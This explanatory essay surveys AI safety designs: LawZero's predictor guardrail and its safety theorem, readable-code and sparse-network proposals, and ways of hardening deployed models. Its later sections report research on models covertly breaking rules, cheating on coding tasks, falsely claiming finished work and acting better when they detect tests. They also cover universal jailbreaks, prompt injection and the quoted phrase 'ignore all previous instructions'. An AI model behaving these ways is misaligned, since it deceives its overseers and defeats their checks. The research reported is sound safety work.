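A predictor can be accurate by making its own predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. To avoid rewarding this kind of behaviour, training has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the training objective, the weight updates and the choice between saved versions of the network must not depend on what the Predictor's answers cause after their release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Training corrects such a forecast if it departs from the posterior, but never because the effect is unwelcome.

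This rules out some ordinary engineering, such as releasing two versions for a month and keeping the one with the better forecasting record, because that version might have done better by influencing events. A company could still record what happened and train a successor on the records. But if it chose between successive designs by how well they sold, it would reintroduce selection for consequences, now between designs. That could favor designs that predict good news, since customers may well prefer to hear it.

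Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the condition, based on futures that are indistinguishable under the prior. Swapping two such futures should not change how training treats the Predictor. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction affects the odds. At the start, every path is as likely as its mirror image. If a Predictor with this symmetry pulled the number towards +5 on one side of zero, it would have to pull it equally towards −5 on the other, so it could not steer the number to +5 from everywhere. It could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They also accept that the condition is hard to check by watching a system's behaviour. They require it only of the training process, since a half-trained Predictor is bound to make lopsided errors.

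Some questions have more than one accurate answer. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of collapse if the published forecast is 2 per cent, but a 90 per cent chance if the forecast is 90 per cent, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate once published. In LawZero's design, the scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the Predictor, selects one using written rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The selection still affects what happens, but people can read the rule and object to it.

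### When the system withholds an answer

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Designers define a harmful event, H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if, by these estimates, releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more.

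In an example from LawZero, a user enters the statement that a certain series of steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55 per cent and estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing that figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the release were 1 per cent, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75, from −4.60 to −0.85. The scaffold would then return the word "noprediction" instead of the 55 per cent figure.

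This comparison assumes that silence is the safe option, which may be false when a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. With α at 0.01, the guardrail would pass a thousand answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.009. If their effects added, the log-odds would rise by 9, multiplying the odds of harm by about 8,000. The safety argument therefore also assumes that, even over a whole deployment, a system using the exact posterior behind this guardrail would not raise the log-odds of H by more than a second limit, A_safe.

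### The safety theorem

With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior, and the assumption about A_safe would be enough to make the system acceptably safe. Real training stops before that point, so the paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the imperfect Predictors that training produces before then. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, with its guardrail in place, it would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with a system that never answered.

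Training begins with random weights and involves further random choices, so it could end up with many different Predictors. Let ν_t(𝒜) be the probability that the Predictor is dangerous after t steps. The training loss measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior, and the authors sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction within a band. The theorem is:

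ν_t(𝒜) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof writes the probability of a dangerous Predictor as an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band at step t. In every band the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times its starting value, and no starting value is larger than R_shell. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so this probability is at most C_bad × R_shell. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

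The theorem is therefore useful only to the extent that both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training rewards harm. Training could favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something the training algorithm responds to, such as the size of an error. They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they have in mind, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, would require many wrong safety judgments that fit together.

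Red teams could prove them wrong by finding many dangerous Predictors within one band, but finding none would not be proof that they are right. Sampling is also difficult in the bands that matter most, because a network with random weights almost never predicts well. Researchers therefore can't generate random networks and count how many of the accurate ones are dangerous.

### Errors with a common cause

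Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 critical messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call this an illustration and note that their theorem does not assume independence. But without something like independence, it is hard to see why R_shell should be so tiny.

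The risk of harm can depend heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose harm requires ten errors, each with a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, all ten coincide with probability 0.1^10, or once in ten billion. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single fault that causes all ten, the risk is at least 1 per cent, a hundred million times higher. Making the separate errors rarer would not bring the risk below 1 per cent, and neither would requiring twenty errors if the same fault caused them all.

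Neural networks can easily have such faults, because the same weights produce every answer. A Predictor that had learned a mistaken idea of how emotional dependence develops could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, so its errors would be coordinated even without a hidden goal.

An appendix to the paper takes up the problem and derives a sharper bound, which is strong because Predictors with the same loss can differ from each other in an enormous number of ways. Bengio and colleagues note that the bound weakens, and can fail, if the harmful errors lie along directions in which many Predictors can vary without losing much accuracy. They expect a misunderstanding on that scale to be rare, since it would contradict other statements in the data and training would penalise the contradiction. That is plausible for a crude misunderstanding of a familiar subject, but in a field with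 little data, less would contradict the mistake. A well-trained Predictor ought to be unsure in such a field, which would make the guardrail more cautious, but only experiments can show whether the Predictor would in fact be unsure.

### Hidden knowledge, agents and honest mistakes

A network may also contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". In LawZero's design, the Explainer's statements feed into the final probability, and training penalises reasons that do not support their conclusion. A false explanation should therefore make the final probability less accurate. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is a partial solution, because a network could hold information that never takes the form of a sentence. For what remains, they rely on the theorem, and therefore on R_shell being small.

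Another objection is that a system that only estimates probabilities might lose commercially to the most useful AI systems, which run experiments, use tools and carry out tasks. The proposed solution is that the scaffold or a separate agent can do these things while the Predictor judges what is likely to happen. The proposal includes no analysis of the safety of agents built this way. If developers trained the Predictor itself on the results of its actions, the safety argument would no longer apply.

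That is a serious restriction, since post-training accounts for much of the recent progress in AI. Developers could probably still train the Predictor on whether a proof passes a checker, because that is a fact about the proof and not an effect of releasing it. But they could not reward it for completing a customer's task, which is how companies train their agents. LawZero said when it announced the paper that there was no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of answering questions, but a customer who wants work done would still give up some performance for safety if the scaffold turned out to be a worse agent than a model trained for the job.

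The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. If the dataset contains too little about a new pathogen, the posterior may give a dangerous experiment a low probability of harm, and a perfect Predictor would repeat the error. The guarantee is relative to the posterior, just as Dalrymple's is relative to a world model, so people have to judge separately how well the posterior or the world model matches reality. The theorem also excludes cases where somebody has manipulated the prior or the data, and cases where several Predictors interact.

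The theorem does not cover misuse either. LawZero describes the Predictor as "neither sycophant nor schemer" but adds that it is no saint, because it has no stake in any moral principle. Someone who stole the weights and ran them without the scaffold would get the 55 per cent figure for the toxin. Contextualization may give some protection against a different attack, in which a document contains hidden instructions to the AI, because "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system as a record that someone wrote those words. LawZero expects partial protection at best and leaves testing it to future work.

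### LawZero's progress and plans

None of the papers on LawZero's research page reports a trained Predictor. One describes experiments, but with existing language models of 8 to 32 billion weights, which could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. As an early implementation of the new training target, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 program that learned probabilities for causal graphs. They also suggest a cheaper experiment, which is to train an existing language model further with LawZero's objective and data. The resulting model would not satisfy the design, since it would already have learned to imitate people, but the experiment could show whether the new training makes a model more honest or less capable.

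Money is now less of an obstacle. LawZero started with donations of about US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, and later won a large grant from the Gates Foundation. In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would help train and evaluate core components at scale. In September the Canadian and German governments committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The Canadian news site BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) that the money would pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. The sum is more than twice the budget of Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, but companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a single leading model. LawZero could therefore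 afford perhaps one attempt at that scale.

In July LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what to sell, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. It first aimed to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president, said a completely new alternative to ChatGPT or Claude might come at the end. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 essay *How to keep AI in check?*. Scientist AI would first be used to check the actions of models such as Claude and Gemini.

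Starting with a guardrail makes adoption much easier. Customers can keep the model they already use and pay only for the extra checks, so LawZero doesn't have to match the incumbent at every task. But the guardrail's knowledge does have to keep up with that of the agent it monitors. If it is weaker in computer security, for example, it may not recognise an attack, and the agents are improving while LawZero is still working on its first Predictor.

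Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, place the Predictor inside a larger system that also limits an agent's permissions, verifies its actions independently and refers some decisions to people. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. Other software checks that the agent has permission and has identified the right target. A separate monitor receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. It never queries the agent or writes to storage that the agent can reach, and it reports to a person or a separate control system. These layers would still offer some protection if the Predictor misjudged the patch, and developers can already build most of them around today's models.

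## AI made of readable code or readable networks

LawZero's Predictor would still consist of weights that nobody can read. Other researchers want people to be able to follow how the core of an AI works. Some would write it as ordinary program code, and others would train a neural network so that it is easier to analyze. These proposals would replace more of today's AI than any others. Their supporters have to answer the old objection that people spent decades trying to build AI by hand, and systems that learned from data outperformed the hand-built ones.

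### Constructability

In 2024 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French centre CeSIA, and Épiphanie Gédéon proposed having language models write an AI in plain code. They called the method constructability, or "AI safety via pull request". A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other programmers review before accepting. In deep learning, a mistake during training shifts the weights, and nobody can say what the shift means. Under constructability, a language model would instead propose a change to the code, which people, automatic tests and other models would check.

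The result would be a collection of narrow programs. A household robot, for example, might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Segerie and Gédéon compare this with Voyager, a system that plays the computer game Minecraft by writing its own functions as it goes. In their version, developers would check all the code before release and delete any function for fighting people.

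Segerie and Gédéon's best evidence that plain code can be highly capable was Stockfish, a chess program that was already better than any human before it used deep learning. Its developers had raised its rating by more than 700 points while keeping the code about the same length. For a more general AI, Segerie and Gédéon imagined someone who learns a new concept every minute for 20 years, or about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, the program would have 100 million lines, roughly the length they gave for Apple's macOS. At 2,000 lines a day, one careful reviewer would need more than 200 years to read it all, and a hundred reviewers would need about two. That is expensive but possible, although understanding how the lines work together is harder than reading them.

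Segerie and Gédéon built a much smaller prototype to recognise one kind of flower in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The language model Claude drafted a diagram of which parts make up which objects, and existing software cut the pictures into segments. They trained one small network to recognise petals and another to recognise the disc in the middle of a flower. They used these two to build a third, which recognised flower heads 85 per cent of the time. The full system identified the flower with 76 per cent accuracy, on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. An ordinary deep network scored 92 per cent, so the more readable system made three times as many mistakes. Its basic parts were still neural networks, so the prototype did not show whether plain code could recognise a petal.

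Segerie and Gédéon called their proposal armchair reasoning and expected readers to think it would never work. They were more confident that it was feasible than that it would be safe. Only a powerful deep-learning model could write such an AI, so companies would have to keep that model inside their laboratories and release only the code. This would take an international agreement, which they thought would be very unstable. They also took as a working hypothesis that the model would not deeply deceive its reviewers.

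The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. One reader cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The hidden behaviour often resembles an ordinary bug, so reviewers who want to rule out sabotage have to rule out nearly all bugs. Strict coding rules would help. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, requires a fixed limit on how many times a loop can repeat and forbids functions that call themselves.

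### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London start-up, had proposed a related design in February 2023. The company settled on this approach to controlling AI "after many months of dead ends", according to its *2 Years*. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gave the aim as "predictably boundable systems", which the company considered a far simpler goal than general AI aligned with what people want.

A cognitive emulation would solve a problem by the same steps as a person, and users could read and edit those steps. Language models would do small, specific jobs within the steps. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) ruled out unlimited scaling, autonomous agents, large black boxes and training a whole system end to end for results. Conjecture accepted that its systems would be less powerful than superintelligence, and wrote that this was the point. But the language model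 inside each step would be no more readable than before. For example, a user could see that the system had summarised a contract before assessing its risks, but not why the summary left out a clause.

A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* asked whether the design could compete with end-to-end deep learning and, if it couldn't, whether Conjecture was relying on lawmakers. By December 2024 the company had recast the plan as "Cognitive Software" in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, by two of its founders, Leahy and Alfour (2024). That month Conjecture also published tutorials on using a tool called Tactics to build a simple text game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. Connor Leahy stopped leading the company in 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

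### Why hand-built AI lost

The commenter had good reason to ask about competition, because deep learning had already replaced a generation of more readable systems. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. Most programs first calculated features that researchers had designed, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and used learning only for the final stage. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network that learned its own features from 1.2 million pictures. It got 15.3 per cent of the test pictures wrong, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Within a few years nearly every serious entrant used deep networks.

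Google Translate began switching to neural networks in 2016, one language pair at a time, starting with Chinese to English. The old system translated phrase by phrase, using statistics from existing translations and a great deal of code to fit the phrases together. Google's researchers reported that people who compared the translations found about 60 per cent fewer errors on average in the neural network's output. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research group, later said that about 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000.

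Conditions for replacing the old systems were nearly ideal. The new systems did the same job, and existing tests showed that they did it better. They learned from the same kind of photographs and translations as the old ones, so nobody had to extract the knowledge in 500,000 lines of code. Users kept the same text box and paid nothing. A readable AI would start from a much worse position, because it would probably do the job less well at first, and benchmark scores don't reflect how easy a system is to check.

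Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed in the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs. This helps at first but eventually holds the programs back, and two general methods that can use more computing power, search and learning, overtake them. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

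Segerie and Gédéon replied that Sutton's "bitter lesson" requires computation and search but not deep learning. An AI could also search by trying out millions of pieces of code. That is a fair reading of half of Sutton's essay, but he also warned against building in people's ideas of how the world divides up, as a hand-checked diagram of petals and discs does. Even Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the chess engine in 2020 to judge positions, because it played better, and they have since removed the hand-written evaluation.

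### When AI writes the code

The stronger reply is that hand-built AI lost when only people could write it. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 100 person-years of work, and that Google's code took something like 1.8 million. If AI can supply as much labour as went into Google's code, what people failed to build with about 100 person-years is weak evidence against the approach. AI agents have since carried out a million-line rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, so the supply of code is no longer the obvious limit.

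People wrote code slowly, but they also didn't know what to write, because nobody can state the rules by which they recognise a petal. An AI that writes code can look for such rules by testing thousands of candidates against labelled pictures, and this approach already works in some areas. In a project called Eureka, a language model wrote short formulas for rewarding simulated robots, and these formulas beat the ones human experts wrote. The formulas only defined the goal, though, and the robots' controllers were still neural networks.

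Segerie and Gédéon wrote that the main uncertainty is whether plain or modular code could ever match a system such as GPT-2, an early language model, or AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess. A search might find a program that matches them but contains millions of special cases, so nobody would understand the whole program even though each line was readable. The method looks more promising for narrow jobs. Another reader pointed out that people already use it when they ask an AI for a short text-matching rule to replace a trained classifier.

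### Networks with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to keep the advantages of learning while making the network itself easier to read. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every weight is nonzero. A neuron, one of the network's units, typically responds to many unrelated things, and a single idea may be spread over many neurons. The researchers forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and the network has less room to mix ideas together.

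The researchers began with a dense transformer. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. The models learned to write Python code, and most had eight layers.

The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did badly at the task.

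The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. The circuit that closes quotations has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it selects the matching closing mark. Another circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. It attaches the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, then looks the name up later.

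The third circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects each opening bracket and averages this signal over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets. With invented numbers, two opening brackets among 20 fragments of text give an average of 0.10 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. But two brackets among 40 fragments also give 0.05, so the model should then close a nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so reading one network had revealed a flaw in others that people couldn't read.

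### The price of readability

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, both to train and to use. This extra computation is their safety tax. If the computing for a dense model cost $100 million, an equally capable sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. An answer that costs one cent to generate with the dense model would cost $1 to $10 with the sparse one. These estimates assume that the ratio stays the same in much larger sparse models, which nobody has built.

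Sparse networks are more expensive partly because of the chips they run on. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work. A sparse network's few nonzero weights are scattered among thousands of zeros, so the chip processes them at the slower rate. Engineers could design chips for sparse networks, but the wiring needed to fetch weights one at a time would take up space, and Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse networks can never fully catch up. Deep learning benefited from chips that already existed for video games, but manufacturers have since optimised those chips for dense networks, which puts sparse networks at a disadvantage.

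Readable networks are also hard to scale. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* explains, setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes it easier to read but less capable, while using a larger model can improve both. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, has 175 billion weights. When introducing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* online, Leo Gao wrote that the cost made it unlikely anyone would ever use the method to pretrain frontier models directly. The team hopes to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and use them to study dense ones, in which case sparse training would help audit existing models.

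A readable circuit may also misdescribe the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on a model trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then tested a nonsense task: continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, although training should not have taught the model to do it. On a real task, many of the circuits gave wrong answers to a type of sentence that the whole model got right 81 per cent of the time. Drori blames the method of finding circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The problem is still serious for safety, because an inspector could approve a model based on a circuit that doesn't show how the model works.

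In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights rather than circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A weight passed only if its rule also worked on new text. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in OpenAI's sparse model and 10 per cent in Drori's, compared with 1.5 per cent and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but the large majority of nonzero weights in both sparse models still have no reliable explanation of this kind.

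A method that takes less compute limits how many neurons are active at once and leaves the weights dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They measured readability by having a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50 per cent for guessing. To match the dense model's text prediction, the sparse model needed layers of neurons eight times as wide.

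Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted a formula to their prediction error, L:

L = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

M is the width of the layers, as a multiple of a basic size, and K is the number of neurons that may be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3 per cent, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. If something like this held for large models, the safety tax would be far below a hundredfold. But the formula comes from tiny models trained on children's stories, and even in those models each neuron has about 500 connections that someone would have to trace.

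A year after OpenAI's paper, the obstacles to weight-sparse training are much the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that sparse models are still hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and that training them takes substantially more computation than training dense ones. Dense models have become far more capable in that time, so sparse models are further behind than when the work began.

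### Whether understanding makes AI more capable

Some people would worry more if this research succeeded. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that understanding an AI well enough to aim it also makes it more capable. He expects a close look inside a language model to show a tangle of coincidences and makeshift solutions, which researchers would have to sort out before they could reliably give the system a goal. The tangle also wastes effort and causes mistakes, so sorting it out would make the system faster and more accurate. Soares guesses that the capability gains would come first, and that somebody else would use them before the safety work was finished.

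One commenter disputed a similar story, that the Wright brothers succeeded by solving steering before they added power. According to the commenter, the brothers spent their time building better gliders and solved steering quickly once they had a glider good enough to test it on. This supports Soares's view that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. It also suggests that more capable systems can make control easier to solve, a more hopeful conclusion than Soares's.

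When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model's bracket circuit, they found that the model loses track of brackets in long lists. An engineer could use that finding to build a model that writes better code, but it does not show what the model is aiming at, if it aims at anything. This fits Soares's prediction that research meant to understand models would help improve their abilities before it revealed their aims. It is a small test, however, and Gao and colleagues used the fault only to trick models and did not report a better one.

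Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a much larger example. Christiano and other researchers concerned with safety developed it to make AI do what people want, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. This supports Soares's broader claim that research on aiming AI tends to make AI more useful. But the method works without anyone understanding the weights, and so do the larger training runs behind most other progress. Soares expected this, and wrote that the fastest route to more powerful systems would probably continue to reveal little about how they work. So far, reading networks has contributed little to their capabilities, perhaps because researchers can still read so little of them.

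Soares's argument also bears on the safety tax. If understanding a system lets engineers remove its waste, readable designs should eventually become cheaper or better, and companies would adopt them for profit. Sparse networks are nowhere near that point, and at a hundred times the cost they offer a reckless developer very little. Segerie and Gédéon warned that the plainly coded AI in their own plan might turn out to run extremely fast or learn from very little data, which could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control.

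## Hardening the models already in use

Hundreds of millions of people use AI models whose inner workings nobody can read, and developers have to make them safer with existing tools. They retrain the weights, put checks around the model and inspect it before release. The leading companies combine these methods, which often makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes.

### Training on written principles

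Human feedback teaches a model which answers people prefer, but the people rarely record why. Developers can instead write the reasons down as principles. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then replaces the human judges and picks which of two answers better fits the principles. In a related OpenAI method, deliberative alignment, a model learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before it answers.

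*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues, measured the effect of such training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, wrote principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about those principles. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. It mentioned them more often after the training, and further experiments showed that recognising a test made covert action less likely.

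In its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act the same way whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) checked this with a programming task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

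The newer model therefore cheated less in both conditions but followed the principle of consistency less closely. The experiment took a couple of days and used one wording, and peralice calls the result tentative. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But the two models seemed about equally bad when peralice looked at weaker graders and at false claims about finished work, so the training had apparently removed the kind of cheating that is easiest to recognise.

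This method requires the developer to do extra post-training, and deliberative alignment also makes the model reason for longer before some answers. Customers need no additional software.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is aimed at people who try to trick the model. Red teams, or programs that imitate them, search for inputs that make it misbehave. Developers pair each input with the answer the model should have given, train on the pairs and search again. In mathematical terms, they look for weights θ that minimise

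average over x of [ max over a in A of L(θ, a(x)) ]

Here x is a request, a(x) is the same request after attack a has altered it, and L measures how bad the model's response is. The maximum means training concentrates on the worst attack in the set A. For a program that recognises images, A can be every change of brightness below a fixed limit, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that none of those changes will fool the program. Nobody has a comparable description of all the ways to phrase a request, so in practice A contains only the attacks people have found.

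Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how much harder models become to break after repeated rounds of attack and repair. According to the UK government, the institute's red teams once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models, they needed several hours, about 40 times as long. The companies had also improved other safeguards, so adversarial training explains only part of the increase. Every system the institute tested still had a weakness, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

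More training can also improve one behaviour while another gets worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests done before the model's release in September and compares the model with earlier ones. Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every reported test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In longer conversations, it was safer than before on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and was the most willing to help with legitimate security work. These results may well be connected, since people who defend computer systems ask for many of the same things as people who attack them. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards that customers' requests go through,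 so the results describe the model alone.

### Classifiers around the model

Those extra safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that decide whether a piece of text is acceptable. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from written rules that, for example, allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial examples of acceptable and unacceptable text, then trains the classifiers on those examples.

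The first version, in 2025, used one classifier to check what the user wrote and another to check what the model wrote. Anthropic found that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It also used 23.7 per cent more computing and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 per cent.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that judges each answer together with the question, because the meaning of an answer often depends on what somebody asked. Most of the work falls to a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the numbers inside Claude while Claude is writing. If ψ is the list of those numbers at one fragment of text, the probe calculates

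p(harmful) = σ(w · ψ + b)

where w and b come from training and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Claude has already calculated ψ in order to write, so the probe needs very little extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per fragment for a probe on one openly available model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training they average the probe's scores over 16 fragments, so that a single odd word does not condemn a harmless answer.

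When the probe gives an exchange a high score, which happens for about 5.5 per cent of traffic, a separate classifier also scores it, and the system acts on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier agree less than two separate classifiers do, so they are less likely to fail on the same exchanges.

Anthropic tested each design by having red-teamers look for a single strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against lists of points a full answer would cover, as in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A strategy counted as a high-risk weakness if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The costs below are relative to the first design.

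| Design | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

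The clearest gain is lower computing overhead. Anthropic puts the final design's overhead at about 1 per cent of the computing for Claude Opus 4. In the newer comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073 per cent with the older design to 0.05 per cent. Anthropic announced an 87 per cent drop, but that figure compares 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent of 2025.

One weakness in 198,000 attempts is also too few to measure the improvement precisely. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would have uncovered 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The three newer designs together provide better evidence. Red-teamers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on them, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate. This comparison assumes that the attackers were equally skilled each time, although Anthropic changed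 the questions and the rewards along the way.

Who attacks a model matters at least as much as how often it is attacked. No participant in the paid programme found a strategy that fully worked on all eight questions against the design with a small classifier and a larger one, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort. However, attacks often make the assistant less capable. In one check, two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent.

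Classifiers also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of the company's most capable model. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and computer security and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Because the model had become better at cyberattacks, Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block more than necessary and accepted that they would stop some harmless work.

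### Looking inside before release

Researchers can use the same kind of access to a model's internal numbers to audit it before release. They look for things the model may not write down, such as a sign that it has recognised that it is being tested.

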